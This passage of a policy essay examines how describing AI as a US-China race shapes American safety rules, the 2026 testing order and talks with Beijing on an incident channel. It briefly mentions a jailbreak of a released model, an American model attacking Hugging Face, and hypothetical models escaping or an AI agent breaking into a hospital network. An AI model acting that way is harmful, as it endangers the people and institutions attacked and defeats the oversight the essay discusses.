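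### What studies of the framing have found

The idea of an AI race is older than ChatGPT. *Contending Frames*, a paper from Georgetown University's research center CSET, searched more than seven million news articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of describing AI. International competition was the most common, ahead of killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. But more than 95% of the articles about AI companies used none of the four, and much of the coverage was ordinary financial reporting.

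Industry describes AI as a race more consistently than its critics use any alternative description. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, analyzed about 300,000 words from politicians, officials, companies, academics, campaigners and the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Industry speakers kept describing AI as a journey in which the first to arrive wins, while campaigners and academics switched between many descriptions.

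Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Most witnesses represented the technology industry, and Leach found that participants dismissed some forms of regulation as anything from unworkable to anti-American. Both this study and Stone's *Narrative Frames* (2026) depend on the researcher's judgment in sorting people's words, and neither can show that a speech changed a vote. Stone also acknowledges that research on metaphors in politics has lacked consistent definitions and methods.

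Experiments show cause and effect better, but few address AI policy. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans and randomly assigned some of them to read a short news item about an arms race with China. Their chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that a message urging the country to stay ahead had no clear effect. A warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war reduced support for more military investment in AI by 27%. Support for military investment and support for cooperation with China were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so many people saw no conflict between them.

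Two other experiments offer less direct evidence. In a pilot reported in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu asked 199 Americans whether the government should restrict or encourage a technology. Foreign ownership lowered support for encouraging it by 0.58 points, about half a standard deviation, but the effect was no longer statistically significant in a second version of the analysis. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States*, which was not about AI, found that messages about a threat from China moved Democrats' and Republicans' foreign policy views in the same direction but did not reduce the parties' dislike of each other. None of the three experiments tested whether talk of a race lowers support for domestic safety rules.

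Polls suggest that describing AI as a race with China has not greatly reduced public support for regulation. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 people, 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), but respondents were not asked what they would give up for it. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose, and most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, as Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Even with that trade-off, more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it.

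Many Americans also think the United States has already lost its lead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, while 12% thought the United States was. Another third were unsure. Among Republicans, 54% said leading was extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. If the race framing holds back safety rules, it probably does so through politicians and their advisers more than through voters.

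### Twelve days in 2026

The clearest case is Trump's decision on May 21, 2026, to call off signing the order on testing frontier models before release, hours before he was due to sign it. He said the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that he also mentioned the jobs AI was creating. He signed a revised order in private on June 2.

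The new version cut the government's time with a model from 90 days to 30, though some people in the industry had wanted 14. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the only other notable change was to add the Commerce Secretary to the consultations. Reports of the May draft had also described a process to "vet" models for security risks, but the signed text does not use that word (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). That change may be mostly one of wording, because the signed order still directs agencies to build a benchmark and decide which models it covers.

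Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former lawyer for Vice President JD Vance, called the result a minor win for the industry. He thought Sacks, who had reportedly raised concerns about the draft, had won the battle over timing but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document. He seems right about the order's design, but losing 60 days is a substantial setback for evaluators, because a study as thorough as METR's eleven-week one at Anthropic would fit into 90 days but not into 30.

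The longer review may not have shortened the US lead by much. Ninety days is half of a six-month lead, but the order was voluntary, and a developer could have kept training its next model while officials tested the current one. Trump's public statements don't show whether he sincerely feared losing the lead or used China to justify a change that Sacks and some companies wanted anyway.

Ten days later, fear of foreign adversaries led to an export order that took Fable 5 off the market, a much harsher measure than anything in the May draft. A reviewer with 90 days might have found the jailbreak before release.

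The shutdown may have hurt the United States in the race. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that anyone could use it anywhere. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a reason not to rely too heavily on certain models. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country was close enough in data centers or chip production to give the administration second thoughts. If he is right, the administration also had time for a slower, more careful review.

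### Which tools does the framing favor?

Describing AI as a race with China does not always block regulation. Biden's advisers were at least as worried about China as Trump's. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every private conversation with Biden's senior officials about AI came back to beating China. Yet Biden made developers report their safety tests. People who see AI as a race can also support opposite policies on chip sales. Biden's officials restricted them to slow China down, while Sacks supported some sales to keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware.

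A more plausible theory is that describing AI as a race with China steers officials toward tools that are aimed abroad, kept secret and run by security agencies. The main federal actions only partly fit this theory.

| Measure | Directed at | Public terms | In charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty, 2023 | American developers | The order, but not the first requests for data | Commerce Department |
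| Testing order, June 2026 | American developers | The order, but not the threshold or framework | NSA, Treasury and Homeland Security |
| Export letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Foreign users | None; a private letter | BIS |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, June 2026 | An American developer | None | White House and Commerce Department |
| FTC investigation, 2026 | American developers | Few | FTC |
| White House accord, September 2026 | American developers | Yes | SI Force |
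| Chip rule on remote access, November 2026 | Chinese companies | Yes | BIS |

Most of these measures concern American developers, but the only two from 2026 that legally restricted what a company could do with its product were export controls. The others relied on consent or, in the FTC's case, demanded information. So the theory holds best for compulsory measures, which the government used in 2026 mainly to restrict foreign access.

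The theory explains less well why some measures are secret and why security agencies are involved. Both export measures were meant to keep technology from adversaries, but BIS published one and sent the other privately. The testing order covers hacking, which the NSA knows well, so the agency would probably have had a role even if China had no AI industry.

Existing law, rather than the race framing, may explain why officials have used compulsory controls on exports but not on the release of models at home, because Congress has given the executive strong powers over the first and almost none over the second. But this cannot explain Congress's own choices, since Congress can write domestic rules itself. Its committees advanced the chip measures by large majorities, while the frontier safety bills did not get a floor vote. Industry opposition doesn't fully explain the difference either, because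 the chip measures threatened Nvidia, one of the country's richest companies.

Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, described the effect to Transformer as an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Supporters of safety rules could do the same. The danger that China will steal model weights, for example, is a good argument for making American developers protect them. But officials who justify every safety measure by pointing to China will find it harder to justify measures against dangers that have nothing to do with China. The Hugging Face break-in was one such case, and showed that an American model can attack an American-based company without Chinese involvement. These officials will also find it harder to make an agreement with Beijing.

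### What an agreement would need from Washington

US-China talks on AI are further along than Trump's public statements suggest. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for what China's commerce ministry called the countries' first AI dialogue. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Bessent proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

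At their Washington summit that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China said of the talks that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

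These are modest steps, and neither government agreed to limit what its developers build. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Earlier international efforts produced little more. Abiri notes that the only firm commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which both countries signed, was to meet again. China has also warned against any international framework that might contain its progress. In July, it launched its own AI cooperation organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

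Still, an incident channel is a sensible place to start. A country can tell a rival that a model has escaped without revealing how capable its best models are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that kind of knowledge makes racing more dangerous. A working channel might also reduce enmity. Amodei proposed a similar sequence to the UN Security Council, starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways to verify them. Altman told the council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, which suggests that developers have more room to be careful than talk of a race implies.

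US chip controls could make a larger agreement with China easier to reach. Looser controls were among Xi's main requests at the summit, so Washington could offer them in exchange for safety commitments. The 18-month ban in the defence bill could make an agreement harder by preventing Washington from offering the most advanced chips. Supporters of the ban would consider that restriction a benefit, since they fear Trump would trade the chips for something unrelated to safety, such as purchases of American coal.

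The incident channel would also work better with the reporting requirement, which Congress has not passed, because the US government can tell China only about incidents it knows of. If an American company's AI agent broke into a hospital network in Shanghai, the White House might first hear about it from China.
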